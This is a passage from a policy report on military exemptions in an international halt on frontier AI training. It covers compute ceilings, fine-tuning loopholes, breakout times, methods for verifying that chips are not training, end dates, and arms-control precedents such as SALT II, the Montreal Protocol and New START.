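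Suppose the state's army starts with DeepSeek-R1 and updates it every night. Under the MIRI draft, it could use 9 × 10^21 FLOP each time, just below the reporting threshold. Each update would occupy the army's chips for 15 minutes. After a year, the updates would have used 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about four fifths of the compute used in the original training, while taking up 1% of the army's chip time. The draft has no rule for adding up such runs, so inspectors would have received no reports.

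Under the European rule, the army could add 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP in a single modification. If the modified model then counts as the original for the next modification, each round can increase the model's total training compute by a third. After 17 rounds the total would be 5.3 × 10^26 FLOP, more than a frontier run of 2025, and no round would have counted as more than a modification.

A fixed limit suits a halt better than a relative one, provided that it applies to each model's total training compute since the agreement was signed. A relative limit would be stricter only for small models, which an army is allowed to train from scratch anyway. Counting all the runs together would restrict the army little. 10^23 FLOP, spread over a year of nightly updates, is enough to train a 70-billion-parameter model on about 650 million new tokens every night. When the allowance ran out, the army could return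 to the original model and start again, losing only the changes it did not repeat.

### The dispute over the SS-25 missile

The closest precedent for this exemption is SALT II (the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*), a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed in Vienna on June 18, 1979. Article X allowed both sides to modernise and replace their weapons, but Article IV prohibited them from testing or deploying new types of intercontinental ballistic missile, except for one new light type each.

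A missile was a new type if it differed from those that had flown by May 1, 1979, in its number of stages or the type of propellant in any stage. It was also new if its length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight differed by more than 5%. Throw-weight is the weight of the load a missile sends towards its targets, including the re-entry vehicles that carry the warheads, the device that releases and aims them, and any decoys.

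According to a press article from the period, *Two Sticking Points of SALT*, the Carter administration first proposed banning every new type of missile. The Soviets refused, and the compromise allowed each side one new type, which left room for the MX missile the United States was planning. A veteran of the negotiations called the restriction only "a gesture" towards the limits on quality that Washington had wanted.

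The Soviet Union went on to deploy two missiles. According to Gertz (1986), it announced in 1984 that the SS-24, a rail-based missile with several warheads, was its one permitted new type. It described the SS-25, a single-warhead missile carried on a road vehicle, as a modernised version of the SS-13, a 1960s design. American officials replied that more than 20 test flights had shown "a completely different missile". They put the increase in warhead weight at about 50%, ten times what the rule allowed.

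Neither side changed its position. The Soviets replied that the United States was planning two new missiles of its own, the MX and the Midgetman (Time, *A report on arms infractions*). In June 1985 the Soviet news agency Tass called the American charges mythical and imaginary (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords*). That October the US defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, confirmed that the SS-25 was entering service and called it an "unquestionable violation" (Los Angeles Times, *Soviet Missile Violates Ban, U.S. Charges*).

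Better measurements might have helped, but the two governments had no shared data. American analysts estimated a missile's weight partly from its telemetry, the readings it radioed to its engineers during a test. The treaty prohibited concealment that impeded verification, and Reagan complained that Soviet engineers were impeding it by encrypting telemetry. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Honor Terms of SALT II Pact After It Expires* reported that his administration also accused the Soviet Union of concealing which launchers belonged to which missiles. The treaty contained no agreed throw-weight for the SS-13, so each government could compare the new missile with its own figure for the old one.

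SALT II never entered into force. Carter asked the Senate to delay considering it in January 1980 (Atomic Archive, *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*), shortly after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Both governments said they would respect the limits anyway, and the United States did so until 1986. In his *Letter to the Speaker of the House of Representatives* (1987), Reagan left SALT II out of his annual list of Soviet violations because the treaty was now "behind us". The SS-25 stayed in service into the 2020s.

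The disputed missile, the SS-25, did less to enlarge the Soviet arsenal than the permitted missiles did. By American count, Soviet ballistic-missile warheads rose from about 5,000 in 1979 to more than 9,000 in 1986, and each SS-25 carried only one. In an AI halt, too, the fine-tuning that everyone agrees is legal could together add more capability than the one disputed model.

SALT II got two details right. First, its reference date fell seven weeks before the signature, so neither side could rush to flight-test a new missile and have it count as an existing one. The list of existing models should also close before the signing, because in seven weeks the state with 10,000 chips could do a run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Second, the treaty compared every missile with those of 1979. If each version had counted as the starting point for the next, ten increases of 5% would have added 63%. The European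 one-third rule would have the same weakness in a halt.

To avoid the mistake of a missing baseline, the parties should record each listed model's parameter count, training compute, scores on agreed tests and a digital fingerprint of its file before signing. Later treaty-makers learned a similar lesson. Scher and colleagues describe how, under START I, signed in 1991, the two sides shared almost all their telemetry, along with the equipment and formatting information needed to read it. The equivalent for AI would be sharing the logs of each fine-tuning run.

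AI has no good equivalent of throw-weight. The share of parameters that a laboratory has changed is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed, because even a small adapter (extra parameters attached to a frozen model) can alter it a great deal. Compute is a better measure, although it measures the work put into a modification rather than its effect.

### Breakout from deployment sites

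Chips that run models can also train them. If the state with 10,000 H100-equivalents declared them all for deployment and then broke the agreement, its training run would pass 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours and 10^26 FLOP in about 117 days. It could also take the best existing model on the list and put 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning into it in twelve days, a hundred times what the MIRI limit allows.

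The parties could lengthen these times by allowing fewer chips. Suppose that 100,000 soldiers and officials each use a million tokens a day on a model with 100 billion parameters. That takes 2 × 10^22 FLOP a day. Chips often run far below their peak speed when they generate text. If they run at 10% of their peak 16-bit rate, the army needs about 2,300 H100s. With that many, a breakout would take five days to reach 10^24 FLOP and about 17 months to reach 10^26. The army could rightly object that demand might multiply in a war. The parties could let it keep spare chips in sealed storage, where removing them would at least raise an alarm.

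No realistic cap gives the other parties time to react to a training run of 10^24 FLOP. They can react to one of 10^26, but only if they notice it in the first few weeks, so they need a way to detect when chips declared for inference are being used for training.

### Telling training from inference

Harack, Trager and colleagues concluded in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They expected only limited verification of AI in weapons, even then. This is a gap in any deployment exemption, since an army will want to run models on its drones and ships. But the chip in a drone is too weak and too isolated to train a large model, so the parties could probably ignore such chips as long as nobody collects them in one building.

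#### Limits on network speed

Thousands of chips training one model must constantly exchange corrections to its parameters, while chips running a finished model only have to receive questions and send back text. An operator could therefore divide a data centre into groups of chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups.

Scher and Thiergart calculated these data rates for Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, using groups of 128 chips. In ordinary training, each group would send and receive about 810 gigabytes of corrections every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes a second. Running the model takes about 85 kilobytes a second, roughly 1.5 million times less. Results from 2023 and 2024 suggested that groups could exchange corrections a hundred times less often and compress them a hundredfold, which would reduce the rate for training to 13 megabytes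 a second. Scher and Thiergart proposed a limit of 125 kilobytes a second, which is enough to run the model but about a hundred times too slow for training with those improvements.

At that speed, loading the model would take about 75 days, so the operator would need a switch that allows a fast connection at set times, perhaps once every 48 hours. Inspectors or cameras would have to watch the switch. Scher and Thiergart rated the method's feasibility as high and thought it would take less than two years to develop. They warned that better methods of distributed training would require a lower limit, and that the limit would not stop a laboratory from generating training data, because that is inference.

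A fine-tuning exemption has a more basic problem, because nothing slows down the chips inside a group. At the usual 50% utilisation, 128 H100s reach the MIRI post-training limit in nine days and 10^24 FLOP in three months. The state with 10,000 chips would have 78 such groups. Slow connections would stop it from secretly training a frontier model, but they would not keep its fine-tuning within limits. They would also do little to prevent open breakout, since a state that has decided to leave the agreement can replace the cables.

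#### Power and electric current

Training also draws power in a recognisable rhythm. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software told training, inference and other work apart with 97% accuracy on models that were new to it. The clearest sign of training came when the chip updated the model's parameters. Disguising training as inference cut its speed by 28% to 69%, and some disguises lowered the detection rate. Fine-tuning with a small adapter was the hardest to detect, and armed forces would have good reason to use it because it takes little compute.

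Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried a different approach on the same type of chip. Inspectors first record the current during permitted work, and an alarm sounds if the current later stops matching that recording. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The test used one chip and a small model, and did not include an operator who adapts to the detector. If the operator secretly trains during the first recording, the monitor can also learn to treat training as permitted, with no sign that anything is wrong.

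Because of that weakness, the monitor becomes nearly useless if an army may fine-tune on the same machines that run its models, since the recording of permitted work then has to include training. The clause should therefore confine fine-tuning to a few separate machines. A single server with eight H100s can do about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP a year, more than the MIRI limit allows for one model. Inspectors could then treat any sign of training on the other chips as a violation, without judging whether it was permitted fine-tuning.

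A meter on a building's main supply would be less intrusive than probes on every chip. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the cycle of computing and communicating that a large training run repeats about once a second. They detected at least 96% of undisguised runs. Only one of the eight disguises they tested worked well, and in small experiments it raised the compute needed for the same result by 93% to 267%. Even then, they detected at least 87% of the disguised runs with a full day of observation. However, all the power data was simulated, and some machinery unrelated to training has a similar cycle. The method is also designed to detect one run that dominates the site, so it would be better at catching a breakout than an oversized fine-tuning job.

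#### Rerunning declared work

Inspectors can check the register that compute accounting relies on by repeating a random sample of its jobs. A secret run of 10^24 FLOP would use 0.3% of the state's yearly chip time. If all jobs were the same size, inspectors would have to repeat about 930 of them to have a 95% chance of picking a false one. For a run of 10^23 FLOP, they would have to repeat about 9,300.

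Honest results do not always match exactly, because chips round their results and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order depends on how busy the server is. A cheating operator can therefore blame small mismatches on rounding. *DiFR* (2025) expected that inspectors would still need statistical comparisons wherever operators use different chips and software. However, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) concludes that inspectors can reproduce the results of modern software to the last bit, provided they know the key settings. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) also applies recomputation to fine-tuning. Its method divides the job into blocks that a checker can repeat separately inside a protected part of a processor, and it accepts small numerical differences.

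An operator could still fabricate the register afterwards. To prevent this, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that captures all traffic into and out of a cluster for later checks, though the design is still schematic. Rerunning also requires someone to handle the military's models and prompts. Harack and colleagues propose building a data centre for this that both sides have verified, but few militaries would send their prompts there today.

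#### Switching the chips off

If none of these checks gives enough assurance, the MIRI draft requires the operator to switch the chips off. In *How to Catch a GPU*, which compares eight proposals for AI agreements, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) regard this as the reliable fallback because cutting the power at one point shuts down a whole site. They consider only technical feasibility. On a military base, the state's own soldiers guard that point, so the fallback works only while the state cooperates.

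An army that relies on its models in combat will also refuse to shut them down when a sensor fails. The parties could let it name a small reserve site that keeps running during such disputes. With 500 H100s, that site would need more than three weeks to reach 10^24 FLOP and over six years to reach 10^26.

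## Setting an end date

A ceiling or a ban on new models limits what an exempt programme may do but lets it continue indefinitely. An end date is meant to close the programme, but treaty drafters use the term for several clauses with very different effects. A sunset clause ends the exemption on a set day unless the parties renew it. A revocable exemption continues until the parties vote to end it, perhaps at a scheduled review. An expiry clause applies to the halt itself, so everyone may train again after a set day unless the parties extend the agreement.

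### Who gains from deadlock

| Clause | If the parties can't agree | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption lapses unless renewed | The exemption ends | States that want a full halt |
| Exemption continues unless revoked | The exemption stays | States with exempt programmes |
| Halt expires unless extended | Everyone may train | States best prepared to train |

Suppose a council of five states votes on the exemption, and each has an 80% chance of favouring it. The exemption has a 33% chance of surviving (0.8^5) if renewal needs all five votes, but a 99.97% chance (1 − 0.2^5) if it continues until all five vote to revoke it. Under simple majority voting, it would survive 94% of the time with either clause, so whether the exemption ends or continues by default matters only when one or a few states can block a decision.

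In practice, votes on renewing exemptions are not independent. The council in the MIRI draft acts by consensus, and the United States and China would each probably have an exempt programme. Each could end the other's by refusing to renew it, so they would probably agree to keep renewing both. A sunset clause therefore needs voters with no exempt programme of their own. Those voters would have limited leverage, because a state that loses its exemption may leave the halt.

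The worst end date for the exemption is the day the halt itself expires. A state that had been training under the exemption would then have the staff, methods and chips to move first, which would give it a reason to let the talks on extending the halt fail. Ending the exemption a year or more before the halt comes up for extension would weaken that incentive.

### One pesticide, two exemptions

Methyl bromide, a gas used to kill pests in soil and stored goods, damages the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting substances, required industrialised countries to phase it out by January 1, 2005, and developing countries to do so ten years later. An exemption for "critical" uses, mostly fumigating soil before planting, covered only the amount that the parties had approved for that year, so it lapsed without a new approval. A second exemption covers quarantine and pre-shipment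 use, which means treating goods against pests at a border or before shipment. This use does not count towards the protocol's limits, and the exemption needs no renewal.

A government that wanted a critical-use exemption had to show that its growers had no technically and economically feasible alternative and that existing stocks could not meet the need. It also had to account for its stocks and submit a plan for ending the use. An expert committee checked the request and could recommend a smaller amount before the parties decided. For 2005, industrialised countries asked for 18,704 tonnes and received 16,050, according to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024). The table gives each year's approved total, including developing countries from 2015.

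| Year | Tonnes | Year | Tonnes | Year | Tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 16,050 | 2012 | 1,261 | 2019 | 117 |
| 2006 | 13,418 | 2013 | 611 | 2020 | 89 |
| 2007 | 9,161 | 2014 | 484 | 2021 | 70 |
| 2008 | 6,990 | 2015 | 745 | 2022 | 44 |
| 2009 | 5,255 | 2016 | 658 | 2023 | 53 |
| 2010 | 3,867 | 2017 | 290 | 2024 | 3.9 |
| 2011 | 2,343 | 2018 | 245 | 2025 | 2.9 |

The American share fell from 9,553 tonnes in 2005 to 235 in 2016, and the United States received no exemptions after that. The last exemption allowed Canada 2.85 tonnes in 2025 for strawberry plants grown on Prince Edward Island. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/8* records that Canada committed not to apply again, and no country applied in 2026. The exemptions had continued for 21 years past the original end date. Some of the last ones had become routine. Australia's, for example, barely changed, from 29.8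 tonnes in 2015 to 29.0 in 2023.

Quarantine use of methyl bromide is still large. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Progress Report* (2026) puts it at about 8,000 tonnes in 2024, roughly 2,000 times the critical-use total for that year. Quarantine use had fallen by only about 20% over the previous few years. Australia imported 750 to 960 tonnes a year from 2017 to 2020, more than in earlier years, according to the Department of Agriculture, Water and the Environment's *Quarantine and Pre-shipment uses of methyl bromide, 2017-2020*. Its critical-use exemption in those years was about 30 tonnes. The amount of methyl bromide in the atmosphere fell for two decades but has more or less levelled off since 2019.

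The duty to reapply probably explains a good part of this difference, but quarantine use was also harder to replace. A strawberry grower can change methods alone, but an exporter must use methyl bromide if the importing country requires it, as India does for logs from Uruguay.

Even so, substitutes existed for much of the quarantine use. New Zealand cut its quarantine use from 857 tonnes in 2021 to 26 tonnes in 2024, partly because stricter safety rules made the gas more expensive to use. Exporters switched to another fumigant, stripped the bark from logs or captured the gas for reuse, but they also moved some of the fumigation to India.

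Nurseries are the closest thing to a controlled comparison. The United States is the only country that classifies soil treatment for nursery plants as quarantine use, and its nurseries used up to 1,476 tonnes of the gas in 2009. Nurseries elsewhere had to apply for critical-use exemptions and have now stopped using it. The panel believes American nursery use has fallen too, but it has no accurate figures.

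The table overstates how quickly growers gave up the gas, because they could also use old stocks. American companies held 12,994 tonnes in 2004, more than the US exemption for 2005.

The size of model an army thinks it needs depends on what its rivals have, just as an exporter's need for methyl bromide in quarantine depends on the importer's rules. Neither the army nor the exporter can easily stop alone, so all exempt military programmes should end on the same day. A military exemption without a cap or a renewal date would probably last as long as the one for quarantine use has.

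### A fixed date, a yearly application or a falling ceiling

A fixed end date is the easiest kind to write and check, but governments can move it. US rules would have ended methyl bromide production by January 1, 2001, but Congress extended it to 2005 (Congressional Research Service, 2004). Congress could do this alone because the earlier date was only in American law. The Montreal Protocol's own deadline held, but the parties began granting exemptions before it arrived. In March 2004 they approved more than 12,500 tonnes for 2005, and later that year they approved over 2,600 more (Down To Earth, 2004).

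With a yearly application, the user has to justify each extension and the other parties get fresh information, but the process is slow. The US Environmental Protection Agency collected requests from growers, sought the parties' approval and then issued a rule allowing production. Each round took up to three years, according to its *Critical Use Exemption Information*. In that time, AI training methods would improve so much that the parties to a halt would be approving a much more capable model than the one in the application. They would therefore have to decide within a few months, and the applicant could not be allowed to train while it waited.

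A stepwise falling ceiling needs no yearly decision. However, a fall that looks steep may not be steep enough to offset algorithmic progress. Critical-use approvals for industrialised countries fell by about 31% a year between 2005 and 2016, an impressive rate for farming. If a military compute ceiling fell at that rate while *g* was 3, each year's ceiling would be worth

0.69 × 3 ≈ 2.1

times as much as the previous year's. With *g* = 10 it would be worth about seven times as much.

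If the ceiling doesn't fall, the exemption has to end before the programme catches up with the old frontier. With a frontier run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP and a constant ceiling of 10^25 FLOP, the catch-up formula implies that this would take 3.6 years if *g* is 3 and 1.7 years if *g* is 10. A five-year exemption would therefore expire well after most of the harm was done. A term of no more than 18 months would be safer, and the parties could make it a little longer if the ceiling fell on schedule.

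### What a known end date invites

The fullest study of how an AI halt might end is by Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. Finke reviews treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, and finds that none sets specific criteria for ending the treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Most only specify how a state may withdraw.

Finke grades several ways of relaxing a halt, and rates a fixed time limit well on verifiability and precedent but badly on accuracy, meaning how closely it tracks whether the danger has passed. A known date also lets developers prepare for a burst of training when the halt lapses, and lets lobbyists time their pressure on governments. Finke nevertheless recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the halt. If the parties couldn't agree on the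 conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. However, a state eager to resume training could refuse both the conditions and the extension.

The end of an exemption creates a different incentive because it makes the rules stricter. An army that expects to lose its exemption has reason to train all it can beforehand, much as American companies entered 2005 with large stocks of methyl bromide. The parties therefore need to limit training most tightly in the exemption's final months. Choosing the right end date also matters less for an exemption than for a halt, because the parties can renew an exemption that ends too early but can't undo the training that follows if a halt does.

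Finke would also let a state leave the halt if extraordinary events required it. The state would have to give four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. A state could use this right when its army's exemption lapsed. With 10,000 chips, it could perform about 10^26 FLOP in four months, so the limits should apply until the notice period ends.

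A state can use a treaty's notice period to prepare for the end of its limits, as Japan did under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The treaty was to run until the end of 1936 and continue after that unless a party gave two years' notice, which would end it for everyone. Japan gave notice in December 1934. Its designers were already working on the *Yamato*, a battleship of nearly twice the permitted weight, and construction began in November 1937.

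New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, took effect in February 2011 for ten years and allowed an extension of at most five. The two governments extended it by the full five years in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Even if both governments had wanted to keep the limits binding after that, they would have needed a new agreement. For this reason, an AI halt should be renewable more than once.

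### How response time shrinks during a halt

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) asks how long two rival countries would voluntarily keep to a pause. Gan assumes that one country leads by six months and that both stop improving their AI models, but their computing power keeps doubling every six months.

If the follower secretly resumes work on the first day, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen frontier. This takes longer than six months because much of the follower's progress comes from absorbing the leader's methods, which slows as the gap closes. A follower that starts cheating a year into the pause has more chips and needs only 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7 months. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to discover the cheating and respond, even though the visible gap between the two countries hasn't changed.

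Gan then works out how much monitoring the two countries need. Each values mutual restraint at 2.5, an unanswered breakout at 3.2 and an open race at 1.0. If one discovers the other's cheating in time, it restarts its own programme and both are back in the race. Let *m* be the average rate of discovery per month and *w* the number of months in which a response would still help. Cheating goes undiscovered with a probability of e^(−*mw*), so a country has no reason to cheat if

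1.0 + (3.2 − 1.0) × e^(−*mw*) ≤ 2.5, which means *m* ≥ 0.383/*w*.

Monitoring costs each country 27*m*. Neither will accept a cost above the 1.5 it gains from restraint compared with a race, so *m* can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.056 discoveries a month. That rate is enough to deter cheating only while *w*, the follower's catch-up time, is at least 6.9 months. The catch-up time falls to that level 18.9 months into the pause, and from then on the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth.

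If both countries promise to do the same verified safety research, restraint becomes safer and therefore more valuable, and cooperation lasts until month 25.5 of the planned 36-month pause. Halving the cost of monitoring instead extends cooperation to month 31.8, when too little time remains for a secret programme to catch up before the scheduled restart.

These dates are illustrative because Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs rather than measuring them. If a country needs two months to restart its programme after a discovery, the base figure drops from 18.9 months to 10.9. If monitoring costs twice as much, or the follower has as much compute as the leader, cooperation is not sustainable even at the start. With the minimum monitoring, a breakout would still succeed 68% of the time, and countries refrain only because attempting one is no better for them than complying.

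Both papers concern a whole agreement, so for an exemption the useful part of Gan's model is the mechanism, not the number of months. The shrinking response time should be a bigger problem when some training is legal, because the exempt programme keeps improving its methods and has an innocent explanation for its clusters. After two years with *g* = 3, the 10,000-chip state would need about two months to match a frontier run, down from 19 when the agreement was signed, even if it bought no more chips.

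In Gan's equations, the response time shrinks only because computing power grows. Freezing the number of military chips would therefore slow the decline considerably, and restricting research into better methods would slow it further. Without either limit, each renewal would leave the other parties with less time to react than the one before.

### The Iran nuclear deal

In July 2015, Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for the lifting of sanctions. The drafters gave the limits different end dates, hoping that trust would grow in the meantime. Several limits applied to centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. Reactor fuel typically needs uranium enriched to 3% to 5%, and a bomb needs about 90%.

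| Approximate duration | Limit |
|---|---|
| 8 years | Tightest limits on testing and making advanced centrifuges |
| 10 years | No enrichment with advanced centrifuges; breakout time of at least a year |
| 15 years | Enrichment to 3.67% at most; stockpile of 300 kg; no new enrichment sites |
| 20 years | Surveillance of the manufacture of centrifuge parts |
| 25 years | Inspectors' access to uranium production |

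A summary by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation is the source for the longer limits. The limits on advanced centrifuges were due to loosen long before the limits on uranium. The Bipartisan Policy Center estimated that from year eight, Iran could have made and stored centrifuges up to 17 times as efficient as those it was running. The Iran Primer's *Timing of Key Sunsets in Nuclear Deal* dates the first of these steps to July 2024, when Iran could start producing two advanced types, though still without rotors, the parts that spin. A small stockpile offers less protection once a country can enrich it quickly. President Obama conceded in 2015 that the breakout time would shrink almost to zero by about year 13.

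The parties should close an exemption in stages, ending permission for research into better training methods first, then for large training runs, and last for fine-tuning.

The deal collapsed before most of these dates arrived. The United States left in May 2018, and President Trump named the end dates as one of the reasons. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019 and was enriching to 60% by 2021. In 2023 a Pentagon official estimated the breakout time at about 12 days. Iran had kept its engineers and could reinstall its machines, so the physical limits delayed its program less than their duration suggested.

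The Iran nuclear deal had an unusual voting rule for restoring UN sanctions. If a party complained of a serious breach, the sanctions returned unless the Security Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. Russia and China could normally have vetoed new sanctions, but under this rule a veto could only help restore the old ones.

This power also had an end date. *The Iran nuclear deal*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, explains that the UN resolution behind it was due to terminate on October 18, 2025, provided that no sanctions had returned by then. Britain, France and Germany therefore had to use the power before that date or lose it. They complained on August 28, and the sanctions returned a month later. Iran, Russia and China rejected the move and treated the resolution as expired on October 18. The voting rule had kept vetoes from blocking the sanctions,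 but it could not make those governments enforce them.

A halt could borrow this rule to suspend an exemption early. If one party alleged a serious breach, the exemption would end after 30 days unless the council voted to keep it. Training would have to stop on the day of the complaint, because the 10,000-chip state could otherwise perform 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in those 30 days. To discourage frivolous complaints, the parties could also suspend the complainant's exemption.

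### What is left when an exemption ends

After a military exemption ends, the state still has its trained models, chips and staff. The methyl bromide exemptions also left stocks behind, and the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel thinks that countries may still hold about 1,000 tonnes they haven't reported. Only countries that apply for an exemption have to report their stocks, so a country can stop reporting once it stops applying.

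When the exemption ends, letting the army keep running its exempt models is more realistic than demanding that it delete them. Inspectors could never confirm that the army had kept no copy, and losing tools its soldiers had learned to rely on would make it fight harder to renew the exemption. The models would join the list of existing models, and the compute already used on them would still count towards their limits. Otherwise, the army would gain a new allowance for fine-tuning when the exemption ended.

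The chips matter more. Suppose the exemption ends after four years, and the state keeps the 2,300 H100s it needs to run its models and moves the other 7,700 to civilian data centres under the halt's normal monitoring. The table shows how long the state would then need to match a frontier training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP with the methods available by then.

| Yearly gain *g* | With 10,000 chips | With 2,300 chips |
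|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 7 days | 1 month |

Removing the surplus chips makes breakout take about four times as long, whichever value of *g* applies. If research has been slow, breakout would then take 16 months, which is enough time for the other parties to notice and respond. If methods have improved threefold every year, the other parties would have only a month, even with the smaller stock. Restricting research during the exemption therefore does more to make its ending safe than anything the parties can do on the last day.

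Staff are harder to deal with, because engineers will still know how to train models after the exemption ends. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up a centre in Moscow that paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research. A similar fund could pay exempt teams to do safety research or verify the halt. Their knowledge would remain available to the state, but they would be less likely to sell it abroad or lobby for another exemption.

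A closing procedure should begin about six months before the end date, while the state still has a reason to cooperate. The state would declare every exempt model, dataset and chip, and inspectors would compare the declaration with the records of earlier runs. No new run would start in the last two months, which would prevent a final rush and delay little legitimate work, since permitted runs are short. On the end date, the surplus chips would leave military control, and any training above the ordinary limits would be a violation. The duty to report should continue for several years afterwards, even if the state never applies for another exemption.

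## Reporting in confidence and checking the reports

A compute ceiling, a limit on fine-tuning or an end date works only if other states can find out what an army's chips have been doing. Most of that information has to come from the army, which will report fully only if it trusts the recipients to keep its secrets. The recipients also need a way to check the reports before they will believe them.

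### What a military report would contain

The MIRI draft has general reporting rules that cover most of what a military report would need.

| What the state reports | When it is due |
|---|---|
| A register of every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, with its location, chip types and numbers, serial numbers and connections | Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, then at least every 90 days |
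| Planned transfers of AI chips | At least 14 days ahead (the technical body must approve them) |
| Training runs above 10^22 FLOP, with the code, the data and an estimate of the FLOP | Before the run starts |
| Broken or surplus chips | With the working chips, until inspectors have overseen their destruction |

The draft sets no deadline for reporting how much compute a run has used, because it relies on people and instruments that watch the chips continuously. An army that keeps foreign inspectors at a distance would have to report this figure quickly itself. In the 90 days between registers, the state with 10,000 chips could perform 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for 77 runs of 10^24 FLOP. A daily total would be more useful, since one such run takes 28 hours. The register can be less frequent because nobody can move and install thousands of chips overnight.

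The parties would also need to know each run's purpose to match it to a project on the exempt list. The articles of the MIRI draft don't require this, but Scher and colleagues also sketch a gradual path to the agreement that does. On that path, the United States and China would first exchange yearly confidential statements on the purpose, capabilities, hardware and data centres of their most consequential AI systems, leaving out weights and algorithms. A very exact purpose can reveal a war plan. If an army reports a model for supplying troops on a particular island, its rival learns where that army expects to fight. Agreed categories such as logistics, translation or maintenance would be specific enough.

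### Who may read it

The MIRI draft would keep the reports confidential from the public but not from the United States and China, the two states with the largest AI programmes. The technical body must pass everything it receives to both governments, unfiltered, so that each can run its own verification. Each would therefore see the other's military reports, and the two might accept this because it is mutual. France or India would have to show its military registers to both without an equal right to see theirs, which is a good reason not to join.

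Article VII of the draft would allow sensitive sites more automated monitoring, less physical access for foreign inspectors, and tighter security around the inspectors who do enter. Scher and colleagues would check military sites even though they expect some armed forces to want no monitoring at all. Automatic equipment can replace some visits, as it does at nuclear plants, where the IAEA has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals. But a camera cannot show what a chip is computing. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical inspection can often stand in for technical methods that aren't ready yet, and lighter access removes that substitute. Until the automated methods mature, checks would be weakest at the sites where there is most reason to hide a training run.

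### Four records of military reporting

Governments have reported on their own armed forces under several agreements, with very different arrangements for checking.

| Agreement | Parties | Reports | Inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| New START (long-range nuclear weapons) | 2 | Every six months, plus 21,727 notifications by 2021 | 328 by 2021 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 193 | Yearly | 200 at industrial sites in 2024; no challenge inspection ever |
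| Biological Weapons Convention | Nearly 190 | Yearly; a little over half of the parties now submit them | None |
| Vienna Document (troops and exercises) | 57 | Yearly, plus 42 days before a large exercise | A state need accept only three a year, plus some visits to units |

#### Nuclear arms: reports that the other side could check

The American and Soviet governments gave each other detailed reports on their nuclear forces. When they signed START I in Moscow in July 1991, they also signed a separate agreement to exchange geographic coordinates and site diagrams, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Related Agreements*, an American legal commentary. They kept this information secret from the public but exchanged it so that each would know about the other's forces.

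New START kept this approach. Each side had to report its missiles, bombers and deployed warheads within 45 days of the treaty taking effect and update the figures every six months, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2017). Either government could publish its own data, but coordinates, site diagrams and the unique identifiers of weapons had to stay secret unless both agreed. The research site Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2011) pointed this out when it complained that Washington was publishing less than the treaty allowed.

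The US State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* notes that each side could make 18 inspections a year and that both used all of them in 2011. The inspectors chose a missile at short notice and counted its warheads. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that the host could cover the warheads to protect their design, as long as their number remained evident. Inspectors at a military data centre could similarly count the chips in a rack while the host kept the screens off and the labels covered.

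The Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance* counts 328 inspections by 2021, about nine years' worth of the full quota. The pandemic stopped the visits in March 2020, and they never resumed. Notifications continued until Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The United States then withheld its own data and notifications, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New START Treaty*. For the treaty's last three years, each government relied mainly on its own intelligence. This was tolerable for missiles because satellites can photograph silos and submarine bases. An AI agreement would lose much more if the reports stopped, because satellite images cannot show what a chip is computing.

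#### Chemical weapons: managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention protects reports more bureaucratically. The state that supplies a document chooses one of three secrecy levels for it. OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements and see only what their work requires, and a special commission settles disputes about leaks.

The convention also has the most useful rules for entering a secret site. A government that suspects a violation can request a challenge inspection anywhere in another party's territory. The host may then use managed access, an inspection under agreed restrictions that protect secrets unrelated to compliance. The host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to checking whether banned substances are present. It may also let the inspectors choose buildings at random instead of opening all of them. If the host withholds full access, it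 must make every reasonable effort to answer the concern in another way.

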